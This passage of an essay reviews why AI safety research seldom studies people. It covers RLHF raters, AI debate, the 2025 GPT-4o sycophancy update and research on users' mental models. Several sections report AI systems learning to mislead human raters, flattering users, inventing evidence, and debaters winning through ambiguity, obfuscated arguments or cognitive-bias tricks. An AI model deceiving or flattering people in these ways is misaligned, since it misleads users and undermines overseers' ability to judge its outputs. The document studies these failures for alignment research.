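By 2021 Garrabrant based the case on a different argument. In a recorded conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant argued that overseers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, and could then forbid all thinking about people. If they allowed it, they would have to distinguish understanding people from manipulating them, which is much harder.

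Shah replied that developers who insist on avoiding human models must give up much of their oversight of a system's reasoning. People can make a system safer by judging how it reasons as well as what it concludes, but a system trained on those judgements will learn something about the people who make them. Without such judgements, developers can still reward correct answers, but they lose a way to correct bad reasoning that happens to produce them. Shah conceded that judging the reasoning would add a good deal of information about people to a physics system, though hardly any to a marketing system, which has to model people anyway.

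Shah also doubted that keeping AI ignorant of people would protect anyone for long. Shah thought a slightly superhuman system that knew nothing about people would probably fail to deceive them, but a far more capable one that wanted resources could learn about them quickly. Garrabrant agreed that the approach wouldn't work permanently, but thought it worth exploring because the alternatives didn't look likely to work either. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. They disagreed less about which tasks to automate. Like Garrabrant, Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

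The proposal to avoid human models is now largely impractical for general-purpose systems. Kumar and Garrabrant had noted that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Leading developers trained their models on human text, and then on people's judgements of the models' answers. The proposal is still practical for specialised scientific programs. Shah's example was AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict the shapes of proteins.

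The audit argument, however, matters more now than in 2019, because leading models have had ample opportunity to learn what pleases people. It gives safety researchers a reason to prefer checks that don't depend on anyone's impression, such as a program that verifies a proof line by line. Here they agree with the machine-learning researchers who prefer scored tests to user studies, although Goodhart's law also applies to a benchmark once developers optimize for it.

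But Kumar and Garrabrant objected to what a system learns about people, and researchers can study people without teaching the system anything. Whether a judge approves 16 or 64 of the 80 bad designs depends on the judge as well as the system. To find out how far to trust the audit, researchers have to show designs to people and count how many bad ones they approve.

### Who does safety research

Some critics think the field's culture explains its priorities better than its arguments do. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined four places where that culture develops: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that these sustain a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its ideas come from effective altruism (a movement concerned with how to do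 the most good), longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future), and the study of existential risk.

They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the dangers of machines far smarter than people), finds the forums, and takes a job building language models, spending evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Someone could follow this path for years without meeting anyone who runs user studies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Universities train most HCI researchers, so familiarity with HCI methods may be one of those strengths.

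This account may well explain how the threat argument spread, but a sound argument could have spread in the same way. It also describes only part of the field. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two academic databases in November 2023 for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following links from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 of the 2,783 they found. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. According to the summary in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), very few dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical fixes.

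Fear of extinction therefore can't be the only reason safety papers so seldom involve users. A researcher making an image classifier work on blurred photographs may see no need for a user study, whatever they believe about superintelligence. The 383 papers did mention people, but mostly as a reason for the research. The largest cluster of terms in the titles and abstracts concerned health, society, trust and accountability, but the most common methods were testing algorithms on data, followed by simulating agents.

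The review probably makes the field look broader than it does to someone inside an AI company. The search term "robust" brings in much ordinary machine learning research, and the review left out forums and most papers without peer review, where researchers worried about extinction often publish. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers about a single application, a rule that might have removed a study of nurses using a diagnostic tool.

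Their 2026 study corrected some of this by adding papers from 35 organisations and a number of individual researchers. It compared the 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences, up to July 2025. AI ethics here means research on harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination. One of the two researchers read the title and abstract of every paper, in random order, and assigned up to three categories of risk and of remedy. Ethics researchers often used participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help shape it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found these methods "almost completely absent" from the safety papers. Ethics researchers also studied people who trust AI too much or too little, while safety researchers concentrated on agents that act alone or deal with other agents. When safety researchers did study people working with AI, they often described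 this as a multi-agent system in which some agents were human.

This is the best available evidence that safety researchers rarely bring people into their work, but it doesn't count user studies. A laboratory experiment on how people read a model's explanations involves people without being participatory, and an abstract may not mention it. The gap may also be narrowing, since the wording of safety abstracts has moved closer to that of ethics abstracts, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike.

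Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom in AI safety and ethics. They took 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then built a network of 4,564 people by linking co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their measure, 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. Only 17 per cent of pairs with one safety author and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with the 22 per cent they would expect if the labels were random.

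Their main finding about bridges between the fields is weaker. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 53 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific authors and would exist between almost any two groups in the network. In addition, 51 per cent of the authors had worked on both safety and ethics.

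The network also measures distance from ethics, not HCI. It is still relevant because ethics conferences are where safety researchers would most likely meet colleagues who work with the people an AI system affects. Roytburg and Miller mention a complaint that may keep engineers away: calls for justice or inclusivity seldom specify what to change in a model or its training. HCI researchers could face the same complaint if their findings don't lead to a specific change.

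### Dangers that depend on what people do

Some arguments about catastrophic risk centre on people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling. They think economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without people. Wages make up about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so firms need people as workers and customers. States need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

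If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps people in charge will lose business to one that doesn't. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil states. These changes reinforce each other, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment, and it could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked.

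Kasirzadeh's similar hypothesis of accumulative risk is that lesser harms build up and weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Jedlička's summary of these harms in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) includes manipulation by AI assistants, threats to digital and biological security, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the remedy for gradual loss of control downstream of the model, in how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met.

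Protection that holds whatever users do would not prevent this slow decline, because the danger lies in what users, managers and officials choose to do. A safety researcher might answer that takeover should still come first, because a slow decline leaves time to correct mistakes and a takeover leaves none. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would be losing the means by which they correct mistakes, such as votes, strikes and protests. That is plausible for the late stages but less convincing for the early ones, when those means still work.

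Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that even these scenarios make people too passive. They include many feedback loops that make matters worse, but none in which people become alarmed and push back. People act on what they believe is happening, as when customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Beliefs about AI could likewise set off resistance or conflict well before the technology itself made it necessary. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that competition would wear down those who resisted. But neither side has much evidence about how people would respond, and they will not get it by reasoning further about AI systems.

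Much of the research this calls for is economics and political science, and watching someone use a chatbot would reveal little about wages or tax revenue. Some is closer to HCI. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems become, and to monitor those systems' influence on their users.

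## The case that alignment research has to study people

Leading developers train their models on people's judgements, a practice Kumar and Garrabrant had warned against. A model that learns from raters what a good answer looks like will also learn the raters' mistakes. Some alignment researchers therefore argue for studying the raters as well as the model, because a developer can't correct for mistakes it doesn't know about.

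### The rater as part of the method

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019), then at OpenAI, argued that alignment research has to study people. They started from the premise that human values are too complicated to write down as rules. A developer can instead ask people many questions about which action or outcome is better, fit a model to the answers, and train an AI system to do well according to that model. If people always answered accurately, the only remaining uncertainty would be about the machine learning.

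People don't answer questions very accurately. They have biases, and they often lack the knowledge a question needs (deciding whether an injury was malpractice takes knowledge of both medicine and law). Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more thought than anyone can give them. The wording of a question also affects the answer. Irving and Askell concluded that whether an alignment method works depends partly on the quality of people's answers, and that only experiments can measure that quality.

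They concentrated on a method called debate. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the developer trains both systems to win. Suppose a traveller asks where to go on holiday, and one system argues for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point but can follow both. The hope is that a system that lies will lose because its opponent will expose the lie.

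Whether debate leads to better answers depends on the judge. It will help a judge who drops a bias once it comes to light. But if the judge likes hearing the bias confirmed, the debaters will learn to confirm it, and the answers will get worse. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only above some threshold of judging ability, and they did not know whether people met it.

No AI system in 2019 could hold a proper debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters as well as the judges. HCI researchers had long done something similar with the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of a machine that nobody has built yet, though Irving and Askell's debaters would not be hidden.

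In one informal trial, two people argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. The judge couldn't see the picture, but each debater could reveal one pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won, perhaps because a judge could ask both sides to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, which is hard for a human liar but might be easy for an AI. In another trial, about theoretical computer science, even the layperson who sat in on the debate believed the liar. That judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised. When the researchers ran a second debate and let the judge ask questions throughout, all the judges picked the honest side.

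These trials were too small to be conclusive. Irving and Askell worried most that human debaters may be bad at lying, which would make debate look safer than it is. They also answered the objection that findings about people become outdated: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." This is only partly convincing, because people's biases may stay the same while the arguments put to them get better. A judge who can detect a mediocre liar may still be fooled by an excellent one.

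### What RLHF takes for granted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. Usually, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score highly.

The reward model usually rests on a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model:

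P(a over b) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(a)-r(b))))

P(a over b) is the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b, r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.73 when a is ahead by 1, and 0.95 when a is ahead by 3. The developer sees only the choices, and looks for the scores that would make those choices most likely.

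The formula allows for inconsistent raters, who sometimes choose the lower-scoring answer, and do so more often when the two scores are close. It has no term for a bias that all the raters share.

Suppose an honest answer is worth 1.0 and a flattering one 0.5. Raters who responded only to worth would pick the honest answer 62 per cent of the time. But suppose flattery adds 1.0 to how good an answer seems. The flattering answer now comes across as worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5 in its favour, and raters pick it 62 per cent of the time:

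1/(1+exp(-(1.5-1.0))) = 0.62

Collecting more ratings doesn't help. The share choosing flattery would typically be about 5 points away from 62 per cent with 100 comparisons, and about half a point away with 10,000. The developer would only become more certain that the flattering answer is better by 0.5, when it is actually worse by 0.5. Training would then push the model towards flattery.

A developer who knew that flattery added 1.0 could subtract it, but they couldn't learn this from the raters' choices, because raters who truly valued the flattering answer at 1.5 would have made the same choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). A person's behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the behaviour. A woman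 who loses at chess every week may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding.

Let R stand for a person's preferences and p for the way they turn preferences into actions, so that their behaviour is p(R). Let q describe a second person, who always acts as the first would with the opposite preferences, so that q(R) = p(-R). If the second person's preferences are -R, their behaviour is q(-R) = p(R), the same as the first person's. Occam's razor, which favours simpler explanations, doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, because it is hardly more complicated than the sensible one.

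Developers can't tell a preference from a mistake by looking at people's choices alone, so they have to make some further assumption about people. Psychologists can help, since they can set problems with known answers and see where people go wrong. But the proof doesn't imply that developers need new experiments every time. Common sense is enough to suggest that people asking a medical question would rather have a true answer than a pleasant one. It is less helpful for judging how strongly flattery, length or a confident tone affects raters, which developers would need to know to correct for those effects.

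RLHF also treats the request as an accurate statement of what the user wants. *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) disputes this, citing findings in behavioural science and HCI that people often start using an AI tool without a clear goal and work one out as they go. A student may ask for the solutions to a problem set but need help understanding the material. The student may then sincerely give the solutions a high rating, but training on that rating teaches the model to keep leaving out the explanation.

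### Approval without accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training teaches a model to exploit its raters. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They showed people outputs from before and after the training without telling them which was which.

Thirty-five readers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. They could see the passage and the model's argument. Ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

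Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions, one based on people's ratings of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. They had too few ratings of programs to fit a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

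| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs that people approved | Share of all judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

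Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the higher approval. Those programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the evidence was more plausible and the model kept to one line of argument.

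Three minutes is far too short to read a passage of several thousand words, so the readers had to rely on the model's argument. With more time, they would probably have caught more errors. Wen and colleagues reply that developers often use ratings from people who spend about a minute. The models were also small and are now very old. A current model would get far more of these questions right, but we can't infer from that how often people would notice when it was wrong. The programming result is also weaker evidence about RLHF, because the reward there only imitated human raters.

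Wen and colleagues could see the problem because they had an answer key. A developer tracking the benchmark score would have seen that the model wasn't improving, without consulting anyone. When the researchers trained models on the correct answers instead of on approval, accuracy rose and people were misled far less often. The experiment therefore supports using an answer key wherever one exists. The argument for studying raters applies to the many tasks that have none, such as giving advice, where approval may be the only measure a developer has.

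Wen and colleagues also tried automatic detection with a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It did little better than guessing on models that had picked up misleading habits by themselves, although a similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

### The flattering update

Sycophancy is the habit of telling people what they want to hear. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

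A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update came to be released. The offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version and the company compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

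Part of the cause was more feedback from users. The company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no figures, so it is unclear how much the buttons contributed.

Critics of benchmarks can fairly cite this episode, but it also counts against the view that collecting more data from people always solves the problem. OpenAI had data from far more users than any HCI laboratory could recruit, but the data were misleading because they recorded whether people liked an answer, not whether it helped them. The useful warning came from a few people who used the model at length and described their impressions, which is closer to what HCI researchers do. OpenAI promised to give such impressions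 more weight and to add tests for sycophancy before release. Machine-learning researchers would like the second change too, because once people have identified a fault, an automatic test can often check every later model for it.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how sycophantic answers affect the people who receive them. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a separate set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

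The three experiments that followed had 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either backed them or didn't. In the third, 800 people chatted about a quarrel from their own lives with a model that Cheng and colleagues had set up to be either sycophantic or critical. On seven-point scales, those who got the sycophantic model felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to make amends than those who got the critical one. The effects were larger with the imagined quarrels. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply affected their judgement of the quarrel just as much.

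People nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, and were about 13 per cent more willing to return to the model. This is the same kind of bonus for flattery as in the worked example, but measured in real people. A developer who trained on ratings given at the end of these chats would reward the replies that made people less ready to apologise.

It is less clear how much of the effect comes from flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared replies that approved of the user's behaviour with replies that disapproved, without a neutral group, so criticism may explain some of the gap by making people more contrite. They had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured what Americans said they would do after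 a single exchange, not what they did.

### Debates with human judges

Flattery should be harder to get away with in a debate, because the opponent can point it out. But when Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people at OpenAI, some dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language, according to *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). As a remedy, Barnes and Christiano (2020) proposed cross-examination, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of its opponent, saved before the opponent knew why the question mattered. This makes it harder to change the meaning of a word halfway through the debate. Experiments with people can only approximate cross-examination, because nobody can save an earlier copy of a human debater.

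They had no such remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater argues for a false conclusion in 100 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step, and perhaps the dishonest one can't either. If the judge has time to check only one step, picked at random, there is a 99 per cent chance that the step will be correct. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because many true conclusions need them.

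This is the best result so far from Irving and Askell's proposal. People standing in for machines exposed a weakness in an alignment method before any machine could have exploited it. Researchers have since developed a version of debate that should avoid the problem under certain conditions, but AISI notes that nobody has tested it empirically. Irving has written that later experiments on overseeing AI systems were too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. The fact that those experiments didn't find any is therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

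Later experiments mostly tested whether debate helps a judge find the right answer, and the results depend on what the debaters know. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that short debates didn't help judges in early experiments. Debate did help when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. In this setting, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Without a hidden text, debate has not consistently beaten asking the judge directly.

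For their own experiments, Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgements from people on ten scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well. In the main condition, judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In a comparison condition, a single model argued for one of the statements, true or false, and the judge could question it. Accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change too small to be meaningful.

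The gain from debate is statistically significant but less impressive than it looks. The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, while the comparison group started just above it, so the debate group had more room to improve by luck. With roughly a hundred judges in each condition, 57.6 per cent accuracy is also not far from chance, and a supervisor who is wrong two times in five would still be a poor safeguard.

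Carro and colleagues found two ways to get more accurate results from the same judges. Grouping judges after they had voted and weighting each vote by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Keeping only judgements made with at least 85 per cent confidence raised it from 61 to 75 per cent, but left little more than a quarter of the judgements. Letting judges talk to each other after the debate did not improve accuracy. These results begin to answer two of the open questions in AISI's agenda, on confidence weighting and group discussion.

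These debaters had no special instructions to exploit the judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied debaters that did. They had language models argue over who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim for the judge to anchor on. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate, with a small bonus for the right answer.

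The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). An effect of that size would reduce the accuracy of Carro and colleagues' judges from 57.6 per cent to about 49, which is no better than guessing, though the comparison is rough because the tasks are very different. Liu and colleagues also discarded any rewritten debate that failed to sway at least one of six language models, so their tricks were better than average. But those tricks came from a prompt, and a system trained over millions of debates to win would have much more opportunity to learn what works on people.

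If people are fallible judges, a developer might prefer to use models instead. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives some support for this. In debates about COVID-19, model judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges. Carro and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 (which could be chance) and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48. These models mostly started with far more knowledge of the topics than the human judges, so they had less to gain from debate. A developer can use model judges where they do well, but has to test each one first, and only people can supply the correct answers to questions about what people want.

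### What became of the call

Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very advanced system might take tens of thousands of people, tens of millions of short interactions, and many social scientists to get the best out of the participants. Seven years later, few of those social scientists have joined the work. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in a workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, that cognitive science has had only a limited role in how companies develop frontier AI. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by an overlapping group, calls the judgements on which alignment depends "strikingly under-examined". *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that HCI researchers have studied people's tendency to defer to machines at length, while researchers on scalable oversight have rarely looked at it.

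Cost is one reason AI development has been slow to study people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a model as the judge. It describes human ratings as expensive and often collected in advance, while training may need a verdict on an answer the model being trained has just produced.

Another objection is that the call led to only a few specialised jobs. A psychologist who took it seriously in 2019 would have had to retrain in machine learning or compete for one of those jobs, and a field can't grow much that way. The workshop proposal is consistent with this, since its organisers are still trying to start a community. But employers may have needed the research even though they funded few jobs in it.

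AISI has done the most to change this. Irving became its chief scientist, and *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment* recounts his keynote in October 2025 at a conference AISI helped organise to bring experts from other fields into alignment. AISI says its alignment fund, which is open to cognitive scientists, made grants of £50,000 to £1 million that year. The institute also has a technical reason to study people. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which sets out how the institute thinks debate could make a system safe, lists "good human input" among the conditions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that Anthropic's research agenda also identifies systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

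The institute's agenda covers auditors as well as raters. Auditors are the people who would check an AI agent's suspicious actions. Nearly everything they see will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare harmful action, and they may not know the code they are reading. AISI wants trials of ways to keep auditors accurate at a reasonable cost. So far this work has more questions than results, and it will have to continue without Irving, who announced in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving to start a non-profit alignment organisation.

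University researchers have begun to respond to the call without waiting for jobs at AI companies. Carro and colleagues work mainly at universities and institutes in Argentina and Europe, and Liu and colleagues work at Brown University. Both teams recruited their judges online, and Liu and colleagues paid each of theirs about five dollars. An ordinary psychology department could run experiments of this size, but it can't change how a company collects its ratings or see the ratings the company already has.

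## What people believe about an AI system: research on mental models

Users act on a model's answers, unlike the raters who judge those answers for its developer. A doctor who knows which patients a diagnostic program misdiagnoses can correct its mistakes, but one who always trusts it will repeat them. HCI researchers therefore argue that developers should study the person and the system together. Much of their evidence concerns mental models, or what users believe about a system. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), earlier research found that human-AI teams tend to do better when the people judge the AI agent accurately.

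### Calculators and chatbots

In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the psychologist Donald Norman described watching experienced users do arithmetic on pocket calculators. He had them think aloud and questioned them afterwards about how the calculator worked. They pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, even on calculators that didn't need clearing. Some said the calculator might miss a press, and others said it had several registers that each needed a separate press. One woman wrote her partial results on paper because she was afraid of accidentally erasing the memory.

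Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable. People forget details, confuse similar devices and can't work through a long chain of consequences in their heads. They also keep habits they know are superstitious, and would rather press extra keys than think harder.

People still acted on these faulty beliefs, often successfully. Pressing CLEAR three times is a sensible rule for someone who uses several calculators and can't remember how they differ. So when researchers find that users misunderstand a system, they still have to show that the misunderstanding causes users problems.

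Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, described two gaps that a user has to cross. The gulf of execution lies between what a person wants and what they have to do to the system to get it. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system shows and knowing whether the person got it. His refrigerator had both problems. Its two controls were labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", but each affected both compartments, so he couldn't tell which to turn. The temperature then took 24 hours to settle, by which time he might have forgotten what he had done.

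Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter demanding the return of a deposit. Typing the request is easy. The gulf of execution lies in knowing that the right letter depends on where the tenant lives and when the tenancy ended, and that the chatbot might not ask for these details. The gulf of evaluation may be wider, because a letter that cites a law looks just as convincing if the law doesn't exist.

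A designer can narrow these gulfs by making the chatbot ask for the missing dates and link to the law, or the tenant can learn to supply the dates and look up the law. A benchmark tests neither of the tenant's skills, because its makers have already worded the question and written down the right answer.

### How researchers measure a mental model

Thinking aloud can reveal beliefs that no researcher would have thought to ask about, such as the one about the registers. But people can't always put their beliefs into words, and one person's remarks are difficult to compare with another's.

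Researchers can instead ask people to predict what a system will do. In an experiment in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants predicted an AI agent's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and earned more for closer predictions.

Another method is to ask people how confident they are in each of a system's answers, and compare their confidence with its accuracy. People are well calibrated if, for example, the answers they are 70 per cent sure of are right 70 per cent of the time. Researchers often sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

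ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Calibration doesn't show whether people can tell the right answers from the wrong ones. For that, researchers use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for somebody who is guessing and 1 for somebody who always ranks right answers higher. In this invented example, a chatbot gets six questions right and four wrong:

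| User | Confidence in the right answers | Confidence in the wrong answers | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 95% | 75% | 0.33 | 1 |

Asha's trust in the chatbot exactly matches its overall accuracy, but she has no idea which answers to check. Ben would check the right answers first, even though he trusts the chatbot far too much.

Researchers can also infer beliefs from the advice people accept. Appropriate reliance means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. These choices directly affect the result, but they don't reliably show what people believe. For example, a nurse who doubts a suggestion may accept it anyway because she has no time to check it.

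The workshop proposal *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026) argues that results from these methods are hard to compare because the methods assume different things about what a mental model is. Researchers do often measure different things. Someone can know how a system works without knowing when it fails, or the reverse.

### Teaching people how a system works

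In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues tested whether ordinary people could learn how a music recommender works and whether knowing this helped them use it. They built an internet radio service that users could correct, for instance by telling it that a song was too mellow. All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on using the service. Thirty of them had another 15 minutes on how it worked, including how it decided that two artists were similar. Everyone then used the service at home for five days.

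The researchers measured understanding with six multiple-choice questions, each about the best way to get a certain kind of music. Each answer counted as 1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by a confidence rating from 1 to 4, so total scores could range from −24 to 24. The group with the extra lesson scored higher on both the first and fifth days.

Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so using the service taught people little about how it worked. But the group without the extra lesson grew more confident in their understanding. Their average confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, about the same as the 5.3 of the group who had been taught.

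The benefits of understanding were less clear. People with higher scores were no more satisfied with the music, and didn't find it more worthwhile to correct the service. People whose scores improved most over the five days did find correcting it more worthwhile, but improvement explained only 7 per cent of the variation in their answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.053). People who enjoyed adjusting the station may also have paid more attention to how it responded. The experiment is good evidence that a short lesson improves a mental model, but it only weakly supports the idea that a better model leads to better music.

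### Learning where a system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people could learn when an AI system fails without learning how it works. In their online game, workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI adviser called Marvin made a recommendation, and the worker could accept it or press a button that supplied the correct answer. To make mistakes expensive, the researchers paid workers 4 cents for accepting good advice and deducted 16 cents for accepting bad advice. Pressing the button earned nothing.

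Accepting Marvin's recommendation therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right, since the expected gain and loss were equal at 80 per cent (0.8 × 4 = 0.2 × 16). The rule for what made an object defective was random, so workers could learn only where Marvin went wrong, not how to do the task themselves.

Each version of the game had 25 workers. When Marvin failed on one simple kind of object, such as small circles, they gradually learned to reject its advice on those objects. One worker began by rejecting it for small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that the colour didn't matter. Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two separate kinds of object, and generally also when the objects had more features to keep track of.

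Workers found inconsistent errors even harder to deal with. When Marvin failed on 70 or 85 per cent of one kind of object and never on anything else, more workers made the best choice as the game went on. When it failed on 85 per cent of that kind and 15 per cent of everything else, the share making the best choice stayed near half.

The payments may explain some of this. In the last version, accepting advice on an ordinary object earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed on such objects, so workers who pressed the button every time gave up very little. But the game also made learning easier than it usually is, because workers found out at once whether they had chosen well. The researchers discarded the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove spam, and may have discarded some who were trying but confused.

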